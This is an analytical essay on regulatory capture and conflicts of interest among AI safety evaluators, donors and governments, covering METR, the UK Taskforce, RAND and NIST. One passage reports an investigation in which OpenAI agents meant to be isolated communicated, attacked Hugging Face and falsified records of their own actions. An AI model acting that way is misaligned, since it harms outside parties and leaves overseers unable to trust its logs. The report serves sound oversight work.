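### Inspectors who can hide evidence

Stigler explained what an industry wants from politicians, but politicians often depend on an expert for their facts. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) models what happens when a company can win over that expert. In the model, Congress decides what to pay a firm but relies on a regulatory agency to find out whether the firm's costs are low or high. The agency sometimes learns the truth and sometimes learns nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found by reporting that it found nothing. A low-cost firm wants the agency to hide evidence of its low costs, because Congress will then pay the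 firm more than necessary.

The firm can reward the agency's silence with a bribe, a later job, friendship or simply a lack of public criticism. Such rewards usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the agency. A bribe brings a risk of prosecution, for instance, and an official would probably rather have the price of a dinner than the dinner. Concealment pays when

*G* > *R* × *c*.

Here *G* is what the firm gains if the evidence stays hidden. *R* is how much more the agency receives for reporting the evidence than for claiming to have found nothing. The firm must spend £*c* to give the agency a benefit worth £1. Laffont and Tirole write *c* as 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost.

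Suppose Lantern, the invented evaluator from earlier, finds that Corvid's chatbot can help someone attack a power grid. Corvid would gain £12 million if the ministry never found out. Lantern would gain £4 million by reporting the finding, and Corvid must spend £2 to give Lantern £1 of benefit. Corvid can therefore offset Lantern's lost reward for £8 million (4 × 2). Since that is less than £12 million, both can profit if Lantern doesn't report the finding.

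The ministry could stop this by raising Lantern's reward to £6 million, making benefits harder to pass on so that *c* rises to 3, or cutting Corvid's gain to £8 million. Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should reward the agency for information but also lower the firm's stake, because rewards cost taxpayers money.

The firm's stake in their model depends on how hard Congress pushes an apparently high-cost firm to save money. Congress pays such a firm for its effort, and a low-cost firm that poses as one can reach the same target with less effort and keep the difference. If ψ is the cost of effort, *e* the effort that Congress asks for and Δ the low-cost firm's advantage, then

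*G* = ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δ).

Suppose that effort costs half its square and that Δ is 4. If Congress asks for an effort of 10, the low-cost firm gains 50 − 18 = 32. If Congress asks for 6, the firm gains 18 − 2 = 16. The lower target halves the temptation, but a firm whose costs are high now does less to reduce them. Precautions against capture can therefore be costly even if nobody offers a bribe.

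If an AI evaluator takes the agency's place, *G* is the value to the developer of launching earlier or avoiding restrictions. *R* comes mostly from reputation, donors' approval and the chance of more government work, since a ministry normally pays for a test whatever the result. *R* can be negative. If Corvid would end Lantern's access to its models after a damaging report, and that would cost Lantern £5 million, reporting would leave Lantern £1 million worse off, so it would have a financial reason to keep quiet even if Corvid offered nothing.

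Laffont and Tirole assumed that *c* is always above 1, but it may not be here. Early access to a model can cost a developer very little and be worth a lot to an evaluator. If *c* were 0.5, Corvid could make up for a £4 million reward with favours that cost it only £2 million.

They also treated the agency's effort to find evidence as fixed. In practice, an evaluator can help a developer by testing less thoroughly, which leaves no damaging result to hide. An outsider would struggle to tell such a test from a thorough one that found nothing. The inequality therefore probably understates how easily an evaluator could help a developer.

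### Influence without payment

Experts and officials may also come to agree without anyone paying for it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) described what he called cultural capture, arguing that American bank regulators adopted the banks' views partly because they identified with bankers, looked up to them and knew them socially.

Kwak cited experiments showing how little it takes to produce these effects. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned platoons at random. In another study, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom researchers had called "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. On relationships, Kwak quoted the blogger Steve Waldman, who felt more sympathy for senior Treasury officials after meeting them and wrote, "I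 have been corrupted, a little." Kwak attended a similar meeting, where the only material benefit was cookies.

According to Kwak, cultural capture is most likely when regulators and the industry resemble each other, have many friends in common and deal with technically complex questions. High status and a social purpose that regulators can share also make an industry more likely to capture them. AI safety groups fit this description at least as well as banks do. Many of their staff trained with people who now work in the government institutes, and both sides want to prevent disasters. An official might accept a safety group's estimate of a danger without checking the calculation because she respects the group's founder.

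This is plausible but very hard to test. The experiments involved games and small sums of money, not regulation. Kwak accepted that researchers could rarely isolate the effect in a real agency, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them.

### Taking critics inside

The official body can also influence the outsiders. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied co-optation in his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region.

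An AI institute could co-opt a critic without meaning to. Suppose it gives Lantern's director a seat on an advisory board. She now sees drafts early, learns why officials can't do everything she wants, and can get small changes made in private. If she attacks the institute in public, she may lose all that, so she writes a memo instead of an article. The institute also gains, because it can tell other critics that Lantern was consulted.

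Outsiders sometimes do more good by working inside government, though, and one well-timed memo could achieve more than ten articles. A drop in Lantern's visible criticism doesn't prove co-optation, because Lantern may be as free to criticise as before. The institute may also change, because officials who need Lantern's support have a reason to adopt some of its priorities.

### Three routes for AI safety organisations

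Critics worry that a company could influence the state through an evaluator, that donors could influence the state through the groups they fund, and that the state could influence the groups it pays. The table applies the terms of the inequality to each route.

| Route | What the company, donors or state would gain | Why the group might speak out anyway | What the company, donors or state could offer |
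|---|---|---|---|
| Company to state, through an evaluator | An earlier launch or fewer restrictions | Reputation and future government work | Access to models, computing power, jobs |
| Donors to state, through groups they fund | Policies the donors favour | Standing among scientists, other donors | Grants, introductions, jobs |
| State to the groups it pays | No embarrassing findings | Reputation and private donors | Contracts, advisory seats, secret information |

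The first route works only if the company sways the evaluator and the government then relies on the evaluator's report. If an evaluator refuses cash, as METR does, the company has to find another way to reward it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) notes that economists often see jobs and bribes as substitutes. A ban on payments may therefore make job offers more important. To look for this kind of influence, researchers could compare an evaluator's reports on models that anyone can download with its reports on models it needs a developer's permission to test. If the second set were consistently milder, that would be some evidence of influence, although those models might also be safer.

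Donors usually have no product to sell, and those who fear an AI catastrophe have no reason to hide a dangerous result, but they might prefer not to publicise a reassuring one. This follows from Laffont and Tirole's finding that a group has more power over the expert when the group benefits from the government's ignorance. Their model also included environmentalists, who wanted the firm to produce less because production caused pollution. The firm wanted the agency to hide evidence of low costs, while the environmentalists gained if the agency hid evidence of high costs. The two pressures added up instead of cancelling out. Similarly, a ministry might learn very little if developers discouraged alarming findings and donors discouraged reassuring ones.

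Donors can also influence the advice officials get without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. Every adviser is then sincere, but officials hear one view far more often than others. Critics say donors linked to effective altruism do this. A researcher could test the claim by checking whether the groups these donors fund publish tests that found no danger, and whether experts with other funders give officials the same advice.

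The state can offer rewards that cost it almost nothing, such as a seat on a board. It can also choose agreeable partners, so that it never needs to pressure them. A before-and-after comparison would help show capture. If a group criticised a ministry less after winning a contract, and similar groups without contracts showed no such decline, the contract would be a likely cause.

Some scholars see non-profits as a protection against capture. Kwak describes a proposal, tripartism, that gives a non-governmental organisation full access to the regulatory process and lets it take action against violations itself. Competition between such organisations is supposed to stop any one of them from being captured. That safeguard would be weaker in AI safety, where few groups are qualified and several may share a funder.

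### Research on influence over AI policy

Little research so far has applied these theories to AI. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande published an interview study of industry influence, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, in 2024. Interviews are a good way to learn which forms of influence informed people have noticed or worry about. They can't show how often each form works, because an interviewee may know that a lobbyist met officials and what the officials later decided, but not what they would have decided without the meeting.

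Newer writers disagree about who would capture an AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies would. They know more than the government, control most of the resources and work in a field that changes quickly, so officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to them for help. That argument gives governments a reason to hire outside evaluators, provided they really are independent of the companies.

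*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that big technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It expects pressure on a central AI regulator from many other groups that AI could hurt, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. On that view, a regulator independent of AI companies could still serve the interests of one of these groups.

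*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites both the interview study and a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on the use of "AI safety" as an argument against regulatory oversight. Other critics accuse safety groups of promoting too much regulation. Critics on both sides use "capture", so the word means little until they say which policy they think the public should have had.

### What a critic has to show

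Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding standard for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In the shortened version of their definition that Kwak quotes, regulation must favour the regulated industry at the public's expense "consistently or repeatedly", and must do so through the industry's own "intent and action". Wallach's review of the book reports their complaint that most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to prove the cause.

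A case that Kwak describes shows how hard this is. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, the bank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because the rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Smiley lost.

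Kwak didn't think this met the strict definition of capture, though it looks like capture. Freeing banks from 50 sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper, so the agency could claim to have served the public. The agency might also have reached its view by reading the statute, whatever Citibank wanted. Kwak didn't think the financial crisis that followed years of deregulation settled the question either, since a reasonable policy can turn out badly. For the same reason, a disaster involving an AI model that evaluators had passed would not prove that the developer had captured them.

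Moss and Carpenter separate strong capture, which makes regulation harmful on balance, from weak capture, which only makes it less useful than it could be. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. If Lantern's friendship with Corvid makes a good test slightly too lenient, the ministry should correct the test or find another evaluator rather than stop testing.

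Their standard refers to a regulated industry, so it needs one change to fit donors. A foundation may openly intend to change policy and spend millions doing so, which would satisfy the parts about intent and action. But if it has nothing to sell and believes its policy protects everyone, the dispute is mostly about whether that belief is correct. A critic who doesn't address that question has shown only that the foundation had influence, which isn't enough to establish capture.

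Officials may also agree closely with experts simply because the evidence persuaded them. The political scientist Peter Haas is known for the term "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts who influence policy through their shared knowledge. Kwak accepted that something similar might explain bank regulation, since officials may have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Both explanations can be partly true, because an official may have sound reasons for a belief and still hold it more firmly because her friends do.

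However, the explanations lead to different expectations. Officials who follow the evidence should reach similar conclusions to experts with no ties to the group who have seen the same results, and should change their minds when the results change. Officials under the group's influence are more likely to change their minds when the group does. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Senior figures criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. They may have been captured or may honestly have thought he was wrong.

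A clearer test of capture would be a case in which a safety group's evidence turned out to be unsound. Suppose officials based a rule on an alarming result, the questions behind that result later proved faulty, and the group still wanted the rule. Officials who had followed the evidence would reconsider it. If they kept the rule and could give no other reason for it, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than a list of shared funders and former colleagues.

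## Do shared funders and staff bias the advice governments receive?

Critics have found many ties between AI safety groups, their donors and AI companies, but nobody has traced a harmful government decision to one of those ties. Much of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The best-known donor in these disputes is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also have a foundation called Good Ventures.

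### Britain's Taskforce in 2023

Shortly before the 2023 summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, looked into the people behind Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times reported the findings in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

Paul Christiano's ties were the most tangled. He advised the Taskforce and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent of what is now METR. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC, and ARC's evaluators were working with the Taskforce.

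The other cases were simpler. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm that took money from two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. David Krueger, a researcher on the Taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from donors linked to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" this money, which makes it sound like income, but grants to academics normally pay for research staff and students.

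The Citizens argued that these people had led the Taskforce and the summit to focus on far-off catastrophes rather than existing harms, such as biased algorithms and election disinformation. It thought this focus helped the big technology companies avoid scrutiny of their present failings and keep out new rivals.

The timing is evidence against part of this, because the Taskforce named its advisers only in September 2023. The government had committed £100 million in April. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* shows that by 18 June it had also announced the summit and given the Taskforce the job of safety research on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The advisers could still have influenced which risks the Taskforce studied, because the June announcement described them only as "the risks surrounding AI".

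Ministers also had a good idea of Hogarth's views when they chose him as chair, because in April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Choosing a like-minded adviser probably did more to set the Taskforce's priorities than any grant to Krueger did, and it requires no hidden payment.

Google's money is a poor explanation for Bengio's advice. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which would have held back Google as well as its rivals. The Taskforce also worked with people mainly interested in AI's effects on society, including Rumman Chowdhury and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project. The Citizens' fairest question was why researchers with a different outlook weren't more prominent.

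DSIT didn't respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice. This was a failure of disclosure, because any stake an adviser held in a company whose models the Taskforce would test was plainly relevant, but DSIT's silence isn't evidence that Christiano had one. The investigation established several possible conflicts of interest, but it didn't show that the advisers had changed a decision or that the public was worse off.

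### What Ian Hogarth had to sell

The government was more open about the Taskforce's chair. Hogarth was an investor in AI start-ups, and DSIT announced with his appointment that he would sell holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It didn't name the companies then, but they appear in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which DSIT last updated in February 2025.

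| Company | Did DSIT consider it within the Taskforce's scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture, an AI safety company | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera, which makes security tools for AI | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI, which makes image models | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal gain |
| Faculty | No | Sold his shares anyway |

Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. If a holding was worth £100,000 then and £300,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. So he couldn't profit from anything he did as chair, or from the general boom in AI shares. DSIT didn't disclose who the buyers were, and they gained from any rise in the price.

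Hogarth also agreed not to share inside information with his outside interests, and to stay out of purchasing decisions about companies he had a stake in. This second promise mattered most for Faculty. DSIT judged Faculty to be outside the Taskforce's scope, yet in September 2023 it gave Faculty one of the research contracts it awarded without competition. The declaration doesn't date the sales, so the public can't tell whether Hogarth still owned Faculty shares when DSIT signed the contract. If he did, the agreement required him to take no part in the decision.

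Hogarth kept his job at Plural, the venture capital fund he had co-founded. He agreed not to take part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, or to share in any direct economic interest in them. The agreement exempted collective funds in which he was only a minority passive investor. His wife kept her investments because DSIT judged the companies irrelevant to the institute's work.

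This agreement resolves most of the complaint about Hogarth's money. Selling his Anthropic shares removed a financial reason to favour the company, but he would still have known its founders and agreed with them about the dangers of AI.

### Fellows, RAND and President Biden's order

The first American allegations were about staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the spread of effective altruism in Washington, quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called it "an epic infiltration". Other researchers claimed that the movement's billionaire backers, who often had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, were trying to distract officials from AI's real effects.

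A fellow who drafts questions for a senator can influence what the senator worries about. However, the host office decides whether to take the fellow and what work to assign. American science societies have also run similar schemes since the 1970s. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress, so the problem of private money funding public staff extended beyond effective altruism.

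Critics feared that the fellows would help bring in licences for advanced AI, which would protect the biggest developers from competition. Anyone alleging capture has to identify a decision that resulted from it, but Congress never passed a licensing law.

RAND is a harder case because it involves an actual government decision. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than anyone had used at the time, and to report the results of their safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of the order and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND did not deny advising the White House, and defended its independence from its donors.

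RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had a more direct tie to a developer. While RAND was advising on the order, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares. Matheny stepped down in December 2023, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was right to leave, but leaving before the order would have given critics less to complain about.

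This is the strongest of the early allegations. A donor with a known interest in AI risk had funded an adviser, and the government adopted a rule of the kind the donor wanted. Even so, it falls short of capture. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from seven companies in July, so it might have written a similar rule without RAND. The rule also burdened OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies the donors supposedly wanted to help. A critic would still have to show that the public lost something because of the rule. The advice also had no lasting influence on policy, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

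### Two letters from Congress

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. They objected that NIST hadn't announced a competition for the money the institute planned to spend on outside AI safety research. They also wrote that too much of the field's research cited other work from the same circle and had not been reviewed by independent experts. Press reports connected the letter with a possible award to RAND. NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

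This complaint was better than most because anyone can check whether an agency held a competition and whether a paper passed peer review, without guessing at motives. The risk it raised mostly didn't materialise, since the institute has rarely paid safety groups.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a different accusation in November 2024. He asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether GovAI, a British policy research group, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States for a foreign government, party or organisation. Cruz saw GovAI's activity as part of a European effort to bring strict AI regulation to America.

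GovAI is foreign, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy and has tried to inform American policy, but none of this makes it a foreign agent. Cruz needed evidence that somebody abroad had directed its work in the United States, and the law exempts genuine academic and scientific activity. The Justice Department isn't known to have taken any action against GovAI. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the other allegations, because GovAI's most prominent donor was American.

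### The campaign against METR

METR came under attack in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators. On 14 September the writer Kevin Bass published a long post on X that he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it, though Protos had not checked its claims.

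Bass was describing indirect funding, not a salary from Anthropic. He argued that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, that the foundation's money supports METR, and that METR would lose support if Anthropic failed. He concluded that METR therefore can't judge Anthropic honestly.

There is good evidence for the first step. Moskovitz confirmed that he had invested, writing, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." The size of the stake is much less certain. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 0.8 per cent stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. Bass wrote that the shares were worth "more than $7.7 billion", which treats the upper limit of an estimate as a minimum.

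He also claimed that these shares make up most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show whether this is true. It lists $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public companies, but it groups private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic. If the filing included the stake at $500 million, and the stake then grew to $7.7 billion while nothing else changed, the foundation would have $17.3 billion. Anthropic would make up 45 per cent of that, a very large share but not a majority.

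The second step is weaker. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. METR's published list of supporters includes neither organisation. It names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, but also mentions "many others", so Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures could still have made a smaller gift.

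Some of METR's money also comes through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which collect donations from many people. METR doesn't list the donors behind them, so readers can't trace all of its income to its source or rule out that a donor holds Anthropic shares.

Bass could have made a simpler case from the names METR does give. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as another. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The announcement doesn't show what stake either man has in Anthropic today, but it gives METR a reason to ask them and publish the answers.

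### METR's rules on money

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by a frontier AI company's employees or at their direction. It used to be less strict. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The present rule rightly covers an Anthropic engineer with valuable shares, who has nearly the same interest as Anthropic, but it doesn't cover a philanthropist who owns the same shares and works elsewhere. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

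According to Protos, METR had received $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, about seven times CAISI's yearly allocation. Protos doubled this to get a yearly rate of $142 million, which could be misleading because donors often promise money for several years at once. With that much money from several sources, METR should be able to survive the loss of one donor. It would be less secure if most of the money came from one or two people, but METR's list doesn't give amounts.

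The most important step in Bass's argument is the last, that METR can't judge Anthropic honestly, and METR's published work is evidence against it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR had also found in earlier research that such surveys are hard to answer accurately. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked a way in which AI could greatly speed up AI research.

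Bass answers that alarming news about AI also helps Anthropic, because it makes the models seem powerful and builds support for rules that suit the company. But then Anthropic would benefit from any METR report, whether mild or harsh. Since no report could count against Bass's theory, METR's reports can't support it either. A better test would be to remove company names from METR's reviews and ask outside experts to judge whether METR treats the same weakness more gently at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google.

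Bass also accused Anthropic's network of paying for frightening journalism through the Tarbell Center, a non-profit that supports reporters who cover AI. Coefficient Giving has made two grants to Tarbell totalling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting. Even if they did, that control would be evidence about Coefficient's influence on the press, not about METR's tests.

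### The marriage and the job talks

The other attack on METR concerned its work on OpenAI. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the break-in with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Cotra, one of the lead investigators, is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Cotra used to make grants for Open Philanthropy.

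A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The public dates support this. The investigators were at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August, METR published its report on 26 August, and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September. But board appointments usually follow weeks of discussion. Cotra would have had a conflict from the day she learned that OpenAI might appoint her husband, and METR's reply doesn't cover the time between that day and his appointment.

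The report itself shows little sign of a favour to OpenAI, because it includes findings that an investigator trying to protect the company would have had reason to withhold. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

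METR's own account of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), contains clearer evidence of pressure. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and METR changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admitted this had affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

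That pressure comes from METR's dependence on OpenAI for access, and it would have existed without Cotra's marriage to Christiano. The marriage got more attention, perhaps because it is easier to explain in a headline.

Job offers create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while assessing the company ahead of its planned stock market flotation. The evaluator could truthfully answer "no" to the standard question about working for both organisations at once, because the question didn't cover job talks. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to please a company they hope to join.

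Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the evaluation business, found a similar gap in METR's industry-wide risk report. Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR and then helped with the report, which covered OpenAI, but its independence checklist didn't include his recent employment there. METR acknowledged that its staff had contributed to the standard behind that checklist. METR had therefore helped write the rules by which outsiders would judge its independence, and those rules missed two of its own conflicts. There is no sign that METR intended this.

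Neither Bass nor Bak-Coleman names a government decision that METR's ties have made worse. The main political effect of those ties so far may have been to harm METR. Curi reported that some White House officials thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top AI companies, while the administration and the industry were looking for evaluators that people would trust.

### One network or a small field?

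Critics and defenders agree on most of the facts but disagree about what explains them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR. He used AI extensively to build the map and asked readers to report mistakes. In his reading, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three.

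One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy, worked at a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding, run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse Hedley of anything, but argues that evaluators need the public's trust, and asks how people would feel if oil companies' shareholders paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

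The comparison is partly fair. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares can give away more money if Anthropic prospers, so its staff have an interest in Anthropic's success even if Moskovitz makes no personal profit. But oil investors rarely fund people who want to slow oil production, whereas donors to AI safety often fund people who want to slow AI development. The groups they fund have sometimes opposed the AI companies. For example, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI lobbied against.

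The people at the centre of the network have close personal ties. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano, while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Christiano has since advised the British Taskforce, served as a trustee of Anthropic's trust, led AI safety at the American institute and joined the OpenAI foundation's board. He left the trust in 2024, when he took the government job. He was an obvious choice on merit for each role, but each appointment filled a place that could have gone to someone who had never worked with the other institutions.

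Defenders reply that shared funders and staff are to be expected in a small, young field. AI companies and safety officials also told Axios that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to testing models. A ban on past ties would exclude people such as Collin Burns, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who was briefly lined up to lead CAISI, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

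The field's small size explains why experts know each other and change jobs within the same circle, but it doesn't explain as well why they share funders. The field was small partly because few donors paid for it, and those donors decided which questions people could build a career on. Researchers who thought biased welfare algorithms were a greater danger than losing control of AI had to find money elsewhere. Donors can fairly answer that governments and other foundations were free to fund such research and that many didn't. But the donors' choices still shaped who counted as an expert when ministers sought advice in 2023.

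There is therefore better evidence that advisers are biased in what they study than in what they find. METR says openly that it thinks AI will probably learn to do most things that people can do, and that humanity could lose control of it. A government that asks only METR about AI will get careful measurements of that danger and very little about discrimination, however honest METR's staff are. The European Commission partly avoided this by also hiring Technopolis, which covers discrimination and free speech.

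## Can a government bend the groups and institutes it works with?

A government can bend its own testing institute fairly easily, because the staff are civil servants who have to follow orders. In June 2026, for example, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and it stopped. Independent safety groups are harder to bend, since they can refuse a contract or leave a consortium. But they can also keep quiet to avoid trouble, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a group was doing this or simply had nothing to say.

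### The Consortium's new terms

In March 2025, NIST sent the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium a revised research agreement. Will Knight described the changes that month in *Wired*, in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also stopped encouraging them to look for models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and to find ways of labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin.

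The new wording followed that of an executive order Trump had signed in his first week back in office, which called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that Trump's directive had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their public partners. NIST cited the same order in May 2026 when it revised the Consortium's scope again. The table compares the three versions, using Knight's account for the second.

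| | Founding terms, 2023–24 | Revision of March 2025 | Terms of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Safe and trustworthy" AI | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | "Innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
| Bias | Find and correct discrimination | Reduce "ideological bias" | Study bias and other flaws that affect intelligence analysis |
| AI-made content | Label it and trace its origin | Dropped | Authenticate digital content |
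| Members' public comments | NIST published members' own words | No reported change | One paragraph written by NIST |

Some of what NIST dropped in 2025 came back. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists authenticating digital content among the 2026 focus areas, and one of the new task groups covers misinformation. The word "safety" has not returned to the Consortium's name or its stated aim.

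An elected government is entitled to choose what its agencies study, and political bias in AI is a reasonable subject. A researcher could, for example, ask a model to write speeches for politicians of both parties and compare the results. But the term "ideological bias" is vague. Suppose a member found that a hiring model rejected more black applicants than equally qualified white ones. NIST might welcome the study as evidence of bias or consider the study itself ideological. A cautious member could avoid that uncertainty by choosing another topic.

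Few members objected in public. One researcher at a partner organisation told *Wired* that the administration had dropped safety, fairness, misinformation and responsibility from its priorities. Another asked what human flourishing was supposed to mean. Both wanted anonymity, which suggests they feared consequences, although NIST isn't known to have punished any member for complaining.

Some of the safety groups that stayed in the Consortium also had closer ties to CAISI. In a March 2026 presentation, a year after the revision, NIST (2026) listed METR, RAND and SecureBio among the organisations that had research or data agreements with CAISI. These agreements gave CAISI access to private tests and to data on how AI was spreading, and allowed it to share tests it had improved.

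The groups could have stayed without giving in. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is the same test whether officials call it safety or security. The groups may also have avoided a dispute over wording to protect the institute itself. Weeks before the revision, Fortune (2025) had reported on planned cuts that threatened it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, publicly warned that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

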